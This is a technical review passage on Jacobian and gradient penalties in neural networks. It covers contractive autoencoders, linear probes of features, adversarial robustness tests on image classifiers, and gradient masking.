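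The error of the approximation depends on curvature. If the loss has a gradient of length $g$ at $x$, and this gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, the first-order term is $\varepsilon g$ and the error is at most $M\varepsilon^2/2$. This error bound equals the first-order term at $\varepsilon = 2g/M$, which is a distance of 0.2 when $g = 1$ and $M = 10$. If a penalty lowers $g$ to 0.1 and leaves $M$ at 10, the distance falls to 0.02. A gradient penalty that flattens the loss at the training points can therefore shorten the range over which the gradient reliably predicts the worst case, unless the curvature also falls.

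Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found a point where the linear approximation fails in practice. They studied adversarial training that uses only the fast gradient sign method, whose single step is the best attack if the loss is linear within the allowed range. With a standard network on CIFAR-10, this training worked for changes of up to 6 brightness levels per pixel. Starting the attack from a random point raised the limit to 9, but robust accuracy was zero at 10.

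In a run with 8 levels, accuracy against a stronger, multi-step attack suddenly fell from 40.1 per cent to zero around the twenty-third pass through the data, while accuracy against the single-step attack jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. The gradient no longer pointed to the damaging inputs, a case of gradient masking. At the same time, the gradients at neighbouring points, which had been similar until then, stopped pointing in similar directions.

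Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the benefit of the random start to shorter perturbations, since the error of a linear approximation grows with the squared length of the step. To test this, they removed the randomness and reduced the step from 8 levels to 7. With training stopped before the collapse, robust accuracy was 45.4 per cent, close to the 45.6 per cent with the random start and above the 36.4 per cent for the full step. They also prevented the collapse by adding a term that keeps the gradients at nearby points aligned. This term limits how quickly the gradient changes direction but does not constrain its length.

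These experiments used single-step attacks, so 6 or 9 levels is not necessarily the exact limit of a gradient penalty. But the penalty has the same weakness, because it too measures the slope only at the training point. Consistent with this, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Wang, 2024) reports that gradient penalties work much better with smooth activation functions than with ReLU. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a penalised network with smooth activations reached 52 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 56 per cent for adversarial training.

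## Tests of how well concepts and classes can be read from the features

A stable probe can still give wrong answers, so experiments are needed to show whether a Jacobian penalty makes classes or concepts easier to read from a layer. In the best-known experiments with a penalty on hidden activations, Rifai and colleagues (2011) tested how well the features learned by a contractive autoencoder served as a starting point for an image classifier. This is a less direct test of readability than training a probe.

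### Contractive pretraining for image classifiers

Without using labels, Rifai and colleagues trained autoencoders with 1,000 sigmoid units on MNIST (handwritten digits, with 10,000 test images) and on a grey-scale version of the CIFAR-10 images. They then used the weights of each trained encoder as the first layer of a classifier, added an output layer with random weights, and trained the whole network on the labels (fine-tuning).

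They compared the contractive autoencoder with five other ways of pretraining the first layer: a plain autoencoder, an autoencoder with weight decay, two denoising autoencoders, and a restricted Boltzmann machine. The denoising autoencoders learn to rebuild clean images from ones corrupted with either Gaussian noise or randomly zeroed pixels. The restricted Boltzmann machine is an older model that learns a probability distribution over images. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the best validation accuracy after fine-tuning, but they measured the average Frobenius norm of the code's Jacobian and the share of saturated units before fine-tuning.

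| Pretraining | MNIST error (%) | MNIST Jacobian norm (×10⁻⁴) | MNIST saturated units (%) | CIFAR error (%) | CIFAR Jacobian norm (×10⁻⁵) | CIFAR saturated units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive | 1.14 | 0.73 | 86 | 47.86 | 2.40 | 86 |
| Denoising, Gaussian noise | 1.18 | 0.86 | 18 | 54.81 | 4.94 | 20 |
| Boltzmann machine | 1.30 | 2.50 | 79 | – | – | – |
| Denoising, zeroed pixels | 1.57 | 7.87 | 68 | 49.03 | 4.85 | 81 |
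| Weight decay | 1.68 | 5.00 | 13 | 55.03 | 34.9 | 23 |
| Plain | 1.78 | 17.5 | 50 | 55.47 | 44.9 | 23 |

The contractive autoencoder had the lowest error on both sets. On MNIST, it misclassified 4 fewer images out of 10,000 than the Gaussian denoising autoencoder, a difference that could easily be chance because each figure has a sampling error of about 11 images. It misclassified 64 fewer than the plain autoencoder.

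Rifai and colleagues report that the Jacobian norm strongly correlates with the final error. Ranking the methods by norm gives the same order as ranking them by error on CIFAR, and on MNIST only one neighbouring pair is swapped. But the norm doesn't reliably predict how much the errors differ. On CIFAR, the two denoising autoencoders have almost the same norm, yet their errors differ by nearly 6 points. The norms for Gaussian denoising and weight decay differ sevenfold, but their errors differ by only 0.2 points. The methods also differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't establish that a small Jacobian caused the better accuracy.

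The evidence on whether saturated units make better features is also mixed. On MNIST, the Gaussian denoising autoencoder had only 18 per cent of its units saturated but nearly matched the contractive autoencoder, so useful features need not be close to binary. On CIFAR, however, the two methods with mostly saturated units were clearly the best.

Rifai and colleagues also stacked two contractive layers and tested them on seven harder tasks, five with digits and two with rectangles. The stack had a lower error than three layers of plain autoencoders on all seven tasks, and the lowest error of any method on four. Although the method is meant to ignore noise, it did badly on digits with a background of random noise, with an error of 10.9 per cent against 6.7 per cent for three layers of Boltzmann machines. This is probably because the penalty mainly removes directions of low variance, while this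 background varies strongly in every training image, so the autoencoder has to encode it to reconstruct the image.

### Directions along and across the data manifold

Rifai and colleagues assume that realistic images lie near a curved surface, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. Slanting a digit moves the image along this surface, while adding random grey pixels moves it away from the surface.

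Rifai and colleagues averaged the singular values of the Jacobian of each autoencoder's code over the CIFAR validation images. The contractive autoencoder had fewer large singular values than the others, and its values fell off more steeply. The denoising autoencoders came second, and the plain and weight-decay versions showed no such pattern. Rifai and colleagues interpret the number of large singular values as the local dimension of the manifold.

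The spectrum only shows that the code has few sensitive directions, which need not lie along the manifold. Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues, in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, put this to use in a way that also tests it. At each training image they computed the Jacobian's leading singular vectors, which are the input directions that change the code most. They then trained a classifier with an extra penalty on the output's sensitivity to these directions,

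$$\Omega(x) = \sum_{u \in B_x} \Big\| \frac{\partial o}{\partial x}(x)\, u \Big\|^2,$$

where $o$ is the classifier's output and $B_x$ the set of leading singular vectors at $x$. The reasoning was that a small shift or rotation rarely changes what an image shows. They report record accuracy among methods without built-in knowledge of the domain, and in some cases better results than convolutional networks. This would be surprising if the directions were arbitrary, so it supports the manifold interpretation. It also means that the code responds most strongly to changes that leave the class alone. A probe for slant might benefit from this more than a probe for the digit's identity.

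The evidence for distances further from the data comes from contraction curves, which plot the ratio of code distance to input distance discussed earlier. Rifai and colleagues measured this ratio between validation images and random points around them. It fell immediately for every model except the contractive autoencoder and the denoising autoencoder with Gaussian noise. Contraction was stronger with two contractive layers, staying level over short and medium distances and weakening only further out.

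However, the curves mostly measure how the code responds to random noise rather than to movement along the manifold. If the manifold has 20 dimensions near some digit, a random step in the 784-dimensional pixel space has on average only 20/784, or 2.6 per cent, of its squared length along the manifold.

### Penalising curvature as well

Because the contractive penalty measures slopes only at the training examples, a saturated unit can still rise steeply a short distance away. Rifai, Mesnil and colleagues (2011), in *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder*, added a term that discourages this. It compares the Jacobian at $x$ with the Jacobian at a nearby random point:

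$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\, \|J(x) - J(x+\epsilon)\|_F^2 \;\approx\; \gamma \sigma^2 \|H(x)\|^2 ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, $\gamma$ sets the strength, and $\|H\|^2$ is the sum of all squared second derivatives of the code. Sampling nearby points avoids computing the second derivatives directly, which would be too expensive.

The two penalties act on different parts of a sigmoid unit's curve. The first is largest at $h = 0.5$, where the curve is steep but straight, so the squared second derivatives sum to 0. For a unit with weight norm 4, they sum to 0.47 at $h = 0.05$, where the curve bends upwards, and to 0.024 further into saturation, at $h = 0.01$. The extra term therefore favours units that are both flat at a training example and some distance from the bend. Rifai, Mesnil and colleagues reported that the resulting features initialised deep networks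 significantly better than those of earlier methods. This result again tests the features through a classifier, and doesn't measure whether the lower curvature made attribution maps more stable.

### What the autoencoder learns about the data

Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what an autoencoder learns if the penalty acts on the Jacobian of its reconstruction instead of its code. Let $r(x)$ be the reconstruction of $x$ and $p(x)$ the probability density of the data. Training minimises

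$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|r(x) - x\|^2 + \sigma^2 \Big\|\frac{\partial r(x)}{\partial x}\Big\|_F^2\Big],$$

and they prove that for small $\sigma$ the best reconstruction function is

$$r(x) \approx x + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(x).$$

The autoencoder moves each input slightly along the gradient of $\log p$, towards regions where the data are denser. A denoising autoencoder trained with a little Gaussian noise learns the same function. The theorem assumes unlimited data, perfect training and a network that can represent any smooth function.

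If the data are Gaussian with mean zero and variance $v$ along some direction, the gradient of $\log p$ along that direction is $-x/v$, and the reconstruction is about $(1 - \sigma^2/v)\,x$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, a direction of variance 1 keeps 99 per cent of its size and a direction of variance 0.05 keeps about 80 per cent. The exact minimizer is $v/(v+\sigma^2)$ times the input, so in this example a penalty on the reconstruction shrinks low-variance directions without removing them. A penalty on a linear code removes every direction whose variance is below a threshold.

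The autoencoder's reconstruction shrinks most in directions where the data density falls quickly, which gives firmer support to the idea that contraction follows the shape of the data. But the reconstruction doesn't determine the code. If an invertible function scrambled the code and the decoder undid the scrambling, the reconstruction would be exactly the same, yet a linear probe that worked on the original code might fail on the scrambled one. Knowing that an autoencoder has learned the data density therefore doesn't tell us whether a concept is easy to read from its hidden units.

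### From fine-tuned classifiers to frozen features

The 2011 error rates are hard to interpret as evidence about readability because fine-tuning changed the first layer's weights. The final error therefore depends partly on whether the pretrained weights were a good starting point. The labels were also classes such as "7" or "truck" rather than concepts that might help explain a decision, and the experiments didn't test whether people could understand individual units.

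The technical report on contractive autoencoders describes a test with frozen features. Rifai and colleagues trained autoencoders with 50 to 400 units on small patches of CIFAR-10 images, applied them across whole images, summed the activations within each quarter of the image, and trained a linear classifier on the sums. This is close to a probe for the image's class. The report gives no accuracy for this test and has a placeholder where the reference to the table of results should be.

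Frozen-feature tests exist for networks made smoother by methods other than Jacobian penalties. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues compared ordinary ImageNet classifiers with adversarially trained ones. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on the activations of the layer before the output for each of 12 other image datasets. The adversarially trained networks did at least slightly better on all 12, although they were less accurate on ImageNet.

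| Collection | Ordinary, frozen (%) | Robust, frozen (%) | Ordinary, fine-tuned (%) | Robust, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| Aircraft models | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Car models | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| Textures | 70.32 | 70.38 | 76.11 | 77.05 |
| Pet breeds | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |

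Averaged over the 12 collections, the robust networks gained about 5 points with frozen features and less than 1 point with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore hide a large difference in how readable the original features were. The small differences in the contractive autoencoder experiments may also hide a larger one, but they could equally mean that the features were of similar quality.

The gains are very uneven, however, and the two CIFAR collections account for more than half of the total. Their images are tiny and had to be enlarged for these networks, so they contain no fine detail. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images of all 12 collections to the same size and enlarged them again, the other collections behaved much like CIFAR. At full resolution, the best perturbation limit for most collections was about ten times smaller than for CIFAR. Salman and colleagues suggest that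 training against large perturbations removes fine details that some tasks need. For example, if two classes differ only in one pixel, and by less than the perturbation limit, a network trained not to respond to changes of that size will not distinguish them.

The comparison also somewhat favours the robust networks, because the researchers chose the best perturbation limit for each collection. A very small limit gives an almost ordinary network, so the robust networks could hardly do worse than tie. The researchers used fresh random seeds for the final measurements, which rules out gains from lucky runs. The texture collection, whose labels are descriptive words such as "striped", is the closest to a test of named concepts, and the two kinds of network performed almost equally on it.

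Adversarial training acts on the loss, and Salman and colleagues didn't measure hidden Jacobians, so smoothness is only one possible explanation for the gains. Insensitivity to some feature of the image isn't enough to explain them, because networks trained on images with altered textures, which encourages them to rely less on texture, did worse than the robust networks on every dataset compared.

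### Noise-based smoothing in a language model

Further training on one task can damage what a pretrained language model has learned about others. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, tried to limit this damage by making the output less sensitive to noise. Their method, R3F, runs each text through the model twice, once normally and once with a little random noise added to the word embeddings, the vectors that represent the words at the input. It then penalises the difference between the two sets of output probabilities, measured by the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence. With two classes and small Gaussian noise, this penalty is on average about

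$$\lambda \sigma^2\, p(1-p)\, \|\nabla z\|^2 ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of one class and $z$ the corresponding logit. This is a Jacobian penalty on the output, of the form that Bishop derived for training with noise.

A variant, R4F, also divides each weight matrix of the output head, the classifier on top of the model, by its largest singular value. This prevents training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the head's weights. The hidden activations can still change freely in directions that don't affect the head's output, so R4F does not fully control the hidden Jacobian.

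Aghajanyan and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa to judge the sentiment of film reviews, froze it, and trained a linear layer for each of six other tasks, such as recognising paraphrases. On every task, either R3F or R4F gave the best result and ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst. Both variants consistently beat SMART, an earlier method that searches for the most damaging noise instead of drawing it at random. In a second experiment, they trained the model on four tasks in turn and used a probe to measure accuracy on the first task after each step. This accuracy declined with ordinary fine-tuning and varied much less with their method.

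These tests do keep the features frozen, but it is doubtful that smoothness explains the improvement. The noise had size $\sigma = 10^{-5}$ and the largest $\lambda$ for these tasks was 5, so $\lambda\sigma^2$ was at most $5 \times 10^{-10}$. The quantity it multiplies would have to reach 20 million to add even 0.01 to the loss. Training also used dropout, which sets a random tenth of the activations to zero. If the two runs of a text dropped different activations, dropout probably changed the output much more than the noise did, and the method mostly made the model less sensitive to dropout.

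The benefit may also come from keeping the model close to its pretrained state, which is how Aghajanyan and colleagues motivate their method. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) supports this explanation. Its method directly penalises changes from the pretrained representations, without encouraging smoothness, and also reduced collapse on Aghajanyan and colleagues' probing test.

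### Probes for named concepts

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to penalise the Jacobian of a hidden layer and then train frozen probes for named concepts. Such a study would have to define its concepts carefully. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that whether a concept is linearly represented is a clear question only for a given model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset. They cite a network trained on games of Othello, where linear probes reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy in predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99 per cent in predicting whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. A penalty that appeared to erase a concept might therefore only have changed which definition of it linear probes can easily read.

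The probe's own regularisation also needs attention, and practice varies. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses none, on the grounds that we know little about how activations for a concept are distributed. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) probes an image model for biological traits of animals. For probes on the second half of the network, the strength of regularisation changed the AUROC (the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) by only 0.008 on average. Strong regularisation lowered the score in the earliest layers, where the traits were weakly represented.

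A probe can be accurate even if the network never uses the information it reads. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, demonstrate this with probes that read the birth years of 8,000 people from the activations of the language model Llama-2-7B. They trained one linear regression without regularisation and others with ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights. To test whether the model uses a probe's direction, they replaced one person's activation value along that direction with another's. If the first person was born in the 1920s and the second in the 1980s, the model's prediction for the first should move towards the 1980s if it uses the direction.

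The unregularised probe fitted the birth years best, with a squared error of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for the best ridge probe. But swapping two people's values along the unregularised probe's direction had practically no effect on the prediction. The squared error relative to the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as without a swap. Swapping along the direction of the ridge probe, which was chosen by the effect of such swaps, reduced this error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained specifically to change the prediction.

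The unregularised probe did worse than the ridge probe on new people, so an ordinary test set would have revealed the problem here. A test set would not have revealed it in a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task, because there the unregularised probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe even on new sequences. Changing the activations along the unregularised probe's directions still had almost no effect on the output.

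Emneby and colleagues explain this with the formula for the weight that a probe gives to one principal direction of the activations,

$$w = \frac{c}{v + \lambda/n},$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the activation along that direction and the target, $v$ is the variance along the direction, $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation and $n$ is the number of examples. Take one direction with variance 4 and covariance 0.4, and another with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without regularisation their weights are 0.1 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$ they become about 0.098 and 0.010.

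Contraction from a Jacobian penalty can leave many directions with very low variance, and an unregularised probe may then give large weights to directions that the network hardly uses. For a ridge probe, the rescaling loophole matters more, because the same $\lambda$ acts a hundred times more strongly when activations are ten times smaller. A fair comparison would therefore put both networks' activations on the same scale, try a range of $\lambda$ for each, and test the resulting directions by intervention.

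The formula applies to regression on continuous quantities, but most concept probes are logistic classifiers. Llama-2-7B is the only large model in the study. Emneby and colleagues also note that regularisation doesn't guarantee that a probe will find a direction the network uses.

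## Attack tests on networks trained with Jacobian penalties

An attack test measures the smallest change an attacker can find that makes a classifier get an input wrong. Most attack tests of Jacobian penalties use penalties on the logits or the loss. The oldest test, by Gu and Rigazio in 2014, used the penalty most similar to the contractive autoencoder's, because it acts on every layer.

### A contractive penalty on every layer

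Gu and Rigazio penalised the sum of the layers' separate Jacobian norms because the full output Jacobian takes too much computation. Each layer's norm takes as little computation as the contractive autoencoder's penalty. They also considered training with input noise, which has a similar effect, but expected it to need many passes through the data.

The first term of their sum is a contractive penalty on the first hidden layer. The other terms penalize the rescaling that would otherwise evade it. Suppose two successive layers of a ReLU network each have a Jacobian norm of 2, so the sum is 4. Dividing the first layer's activations by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but the norms become 0.2 and 20, and the sum rises to 20.2.

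Their attack looks for a perturbation $r$ that minimises

$$c\,\|r\| + L(x + r, l),$$

where $l$ is a wrong label chosen by the attacker and $L$ is the classifier's loss for that label. A large $c$ keeps the perturbation small, while a small $c$ makes success more likely. The original version of the attack searches for the best $c$ for each image. To save time, Gu and Rigazio used a single $c$ for each network, chosen to keep the perturbations as small as possible while at least 99 per cent of the images were misclassified. Some images probably received a larger perturbation than they needed, so the average distortion overstates the true minimum.

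They ran the attack on four MNIST classifiers, with and without the penalty:

| Network | Clean error, ordinary (%) | Clean error, penalty (%) | Distortion, ordinary | Distortion, penalty | Rise in distortion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.084 | 0.107 | 27 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.087 | 0.102 | 17 |
| Autoencoder features, 400 units | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.098 | 0.106 | 8 |
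| Convolutional | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.095 | 0.106 | 12 |

The attack still fooled the penalised networks on every image, but it needed a somewhat larger perturbation. Gu and Rigazio define distortion as the mean squared change per pixel. If the figures are in those units, a 27 per cent rise in distortion means that the perturbation became only 13 per cent longer.

Training the 200-unit network with Gaussian noise added at every layer worked almost as well as the penalty. The clean error was the same, 2.0 per cent, and the distortion was 0.099 instead of 0.102. No measure of variation between training runs was reported, so this difference could be chance. According to Hoffman and colleagues, other researchers later reported that layer-wise penalties reduced accuracy on clean images and improved robustness only slightly.

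### Penalties on the logits

In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) penalised the Jacobian of the logits. They trained each network normally, then continued training with the penalty, so the method also works on pretrained networks.

They justify the penalty with a bound on the distance to the nearest decision boundary. Like Etmann and colleagues, they estimate this distance by dividing the lead of one logit over another by the length of the difference between their gradients. The two gradients are rows of the Jacobian $J$, so the length of their difference is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\|J\|_F$. The distance $d$ therefore satisfies

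$$d \;\ge\; \frac{\min_{k \ne c}\,(z_c - z_k)}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J\|_F},$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of the correct class. With a lead of 4 and a Frobenius norm of 5, the nearest boundary is at least 0.57 away, as long as the linear approximation holds that far. The classification loss increases the lead, while the penalty reduces the norm.

Jakubovitz and Giryes measured this norm on MNIST images before and after an attack called DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a plane and moves the image towards it. For an ordinary network, the average norm was 0.140 on the original images and 0.188 on the perturbed ones. With the penalty, it was 0.032 and 0.055. The penalised network had a lower norm on both sets of images, but the attack raised its norm by 75 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary network. With adversarial training, the norm hardly changed, from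 0.141 to 0.143. This fits the theoretical concern that a penalty flattens the function most at the data points.

They tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. It did better than adversarial training and two other gradient penalties against DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, and was competitive against a third attack, which alters pixels with especially large gradients. Combining the penalty with adversarial training improved robustness further.

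Jakubovitz and Giryes also applied the penalty one or two layers before the logits, which generally gave less robustness than penalising the logits. This is probably the most direct evidence on whether penalising hidden activations protects a classifier as well as penalising its output. The bound suggests why it protects less well, since the bound depends on the logits' Jacobian, and the layers after the penalised one can still amplify small changes.

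Hoffman and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to test a penalty on the Jacobian of the logits. On MNIST, it reduced the average Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1, and accuracy was 98.9 per cent without the penalty and 99.0 per cent with it. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a small convolutional network's norm from 115.1 to 4.0 and its accuracy from 76.8 to 75.4 per cent. Dropout raised that network's accuracy to 80.7 per cent and its norm to 184.2, so a network with a large Jacobian norm can still be accurate on clean images.

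The experiments used two stronger attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps and moves the image back whenever it exceeds the allowed limit. In these tests, each step changed a pixel by one brightness level, with a limit of 32 levels on MNIST. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. On MNIST, the penalised network resisted both attacks better than an adversarially trained one.

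However, the adversarial training in this comparison was weak. It used single-step perturbations of at most 0.01 of the pixel range (about 2.6 brightness levels), less than a tenth of what the PGD attack allowed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a Jacobian penalty protects better than adversarial training with perturbations as large as the attack's.

Hoffman and colleagues trained one ImageNet network for each penalty strength. The penalty helped against both attacks but not visibly against random noise. This is surprising, because the Frobenius norm determines the average effect of small random steps. They suggest the network may already have been resistant to noise without the penalty, but they didn't test this.

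### The direction of the gradient

If a small Jacobian were all that mattered, the network with the smallest norm would be the most robust. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack and colleagues found otherwise. They compared a penalty on the full logit Jacobian with a method that also controls the direction of the gradient. Its loss is

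$$L - \lambda_d \cos\big(\nabla z_c,\, I(x)\big) + \lambda_m \|\nabla z_c\|,$$

where $\nabla z_c$ is the gradient of the correct class's logit and $I(x)$ is a target attribution map for the image. The cosine term rewards a gradient that points the same way as the target map, and the last term keeps the gradient small.

The targets were SmoothGrad maps from an adversarially trained network, each made by averaging the gradients of 50 noisy copies of an image. Values close to the map's mean were then set to zero, leaving only the strongest parts. The paper presents the method as a way to study robustness and not as a practical defence, because it needs a robust network to begin with.

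The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 networks under a 40-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 or 8 brightness levels.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy, 4 levels (%) | Accuracy, 8 levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Full Jacobian penalty | 85.41 | 32.27 | 2.51 |
| Target map from ordinary network | 84.39 | 28.00 | 1.84 |
| Target map from robust network, pixels scrambled | 85.70 | 29.19 | 1.87 |
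| Target map from robust network | 85.69 | 46.64 | 14.25 |
| Adversarial training | 90.34 | 59.43 | 25.37 |

The full Jacobian penalty produced lower Jacobian norms than training towards the robust network's maps, but accuracy was also lower under every attack, by up to 14.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.8 on MNIST.

Noack and colleagues then used a permutation test to separate the effect of the gradient's size from that of its direction. On MNIST, they moved between 10 and 100 per cent of each target map's pixels to random positions, which kept the map's values but destroyed its pattern, and trained new networks with the same settings. As they scrambled more pixels, accuracy under attack fell even though the gradients became smaller, so the size of the gradient cannot explain the loss of robustness.

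Gradient size still mattered. When an attacker could change each pixel by a fifth of its range, accuracy was 9.3 per cent with ordinary training, 54.4 per cent with fully scrambled targets, and 66.9 per cent with intact ones. Training with scrambled targets thus achieved 45 of the 58 percentage points gained with intact ones, presumably because it made the gradients smaller. The remaining 13 points may overstate the benefit of a good gradient direction, because aligning gradients with a scrambled map may itself do harm. Clean accuracy also fell from about 98.1 to 97.4 per cent as the scrambling increased.

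Noack and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients help to make a network robust. Another explanation is that the target maps transfer what the robust network learned about which pixels are reliable. Against this, they note that SmoothGrad maps usually worked better as targets than plain gradients from the same robust network. But SmoothGrad averages gradients over nearby points, so its maps may have trained the new network to behave consistently over a larger region. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network gave no more robustness than scrambled maps, so smoothing alone was not enough. They judged interpretability by looking at the maps themselves and did not test it on other people.

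### Gradient masking

Accuracy under an attack is only an upper limit on a network's robustness, because a better attack might find perturbations that this one missed. Gradient masking makes such misses especially likely. For example, suppose a classifier's score is constant within 0.10 units of an image, then drops sharply in one direction, changing the predicted class at 0.12 units. The gradient at the original image is zero, so a gradient-based attack can't use it to choose a direction, even though an adversarial image is only 0.12 units away.

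Hoffman and colleagues observed masking in defensive distillation, a defence that divides the logits by a constant called the temperature during training. With a temperature of 100, the network needs very large logits to make confident predictions. If the network is used without the division and one logit exceeds another by 500, the loss gradient is proportional to about $e^{-500}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The network appeared robust to the fast gradient sign method and PGD, but was fragile when the attack used the training temperature.

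A Jacobian penalty could also cause masking. It rewards a small slope at the training examples even if the function becomes steep a short distance away, and a loss-gradient penalty can be lowered by making predictions more confident. Several tests can reveal such problems:

- **More steps.** An attack with many small steps should succeed at least as often as a single large step. The evaluator should also keep adding steps until more of them make no difference.
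- **Larger perturbations.** Accuracy should fall to zero as the limit grows, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image completely.
- **Attacks without gradients.** Some attacks try changes and look only at the network's output. If they succeed where a gradient attack fails, the gradients were probably misleading.
- **Transferred examples.** An evaluator can create adversarial images for another network and try them on the defended one. If they fool it more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack has missed vulnerabilities.

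Transferred examples cannot replace an attack on the complete system. Gu and Rigazio placed an autoencoder in front of a digit classifier to clean up adversarial images, which reduced the error on such images from 99.9 to 2.3 per cent. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier together, they needed an average distortion of only 0.049, compared with 0.084 for the classifier alone, so the defence had made the system easier to attack.

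*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that researchers later found many proposed defences had relied on masked gradients, which led to more standardised tests. The most common is AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning for each defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes its four parts. Two are versions of PGD, one of which uses a ratio of logit differences instead of the usual loss. Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so very large logits no longer mask the gradient, as they did in distillation. The third searches for a nearby decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out that this makes masking unlikely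 to have inflated the result.

The choice of attack can make a large difference to measured accuracy, even for adversarially trained networks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a network trained with a variant of the fast gradient sign method had 51.31 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack, but 42.43 per cent under AutoAttack.

By these standards, the early evidence for Jacobian penalties is incomplete. Gu and Rigazio's attack succeeded on every image, so masking did not block it, but a better attack might have succeeded with less distortion. Jakubovitz and Giryes used three attacks that all depend on gradients, and one takes only a single step. Noack and colleagues used 40 steps and three random starting points, but averaged the accuracy over the three runs. A stricter evaluation would count an image as robust only if the network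 classified it correctly in all three.

As expected, Carlini–Wagner was the strongest attack Hoffman and colleagues used, followed by PGD, the fast gradient sign method and random noise. However, it failed on some images with their larger CIFAR-10 network and on ImageNet, no matter how large the perturbation. A large enough perturbation can fool any classifier, so these failures point to a problem with the attack, whose settings they had not tuned carefully. The robustness figures for those networks are therefore probably too high.

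### A loss-gradient penalty under AutoAttack

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues provide much stronger evidence, but for a penalty on the loss gradient rather than on hidden activations. They added the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries to the training loss of a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier with smooth activation functions. This penalty approximates training against an attacker who may change every pixel by a small amount.

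They compared it on ImageNet with adversarial training that used a three-step PGD attack. Both methods started from the same kind of pretrained network. Accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | 1 level (%) | 2 levels (%) | 4 levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

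Training with the penalty took about 63 per cent as long as adversarial training and used no perturbed images. A somewhat stronger penalty increased accuracy at 4 levels to 52.48 per cent but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

The network also passed the main tests for gradient masking. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based parts increased the attack's success by only 0.02 points, and adding more attacks increased it by 0.08. Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbations grew. The penalised network's accuracy was 54 per cent under a direct 100-step PGD attack and 63.6 per cent on adversarial images transferred from the adversarially trained network. The direct attack was therefore more effective, as expected when gradients are not masked.

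A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 also found no sign that the penalty hides vulnerabilities more than adversarial training does. With perturbations of up to 8 levels, switching from a 50-step PGD attack to AutoAttack reduced accuracy by about 7 points in both cases, from 46.7 to 39.6 per cent with the penalty and from 48.9 to 42.1 per cent with adversarial training.

The loss-gradient penalty needed smooth activation functions to work well. To isolate their effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50, an older convolutional network with ReLU activations, and made a second version with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape. They briefly retrained both versions to recover their accuracy before applying the penalty or adversarial training. With the penalty, the ReLU version reached only 6.8 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack and 16.9 per cent on clean images, while the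 GELU version reached 30.0 and 60.3 per cent. With adversarial training, switching to GELU raised robust accuracy by only one point, from 31.6 to 32.6 per cent.

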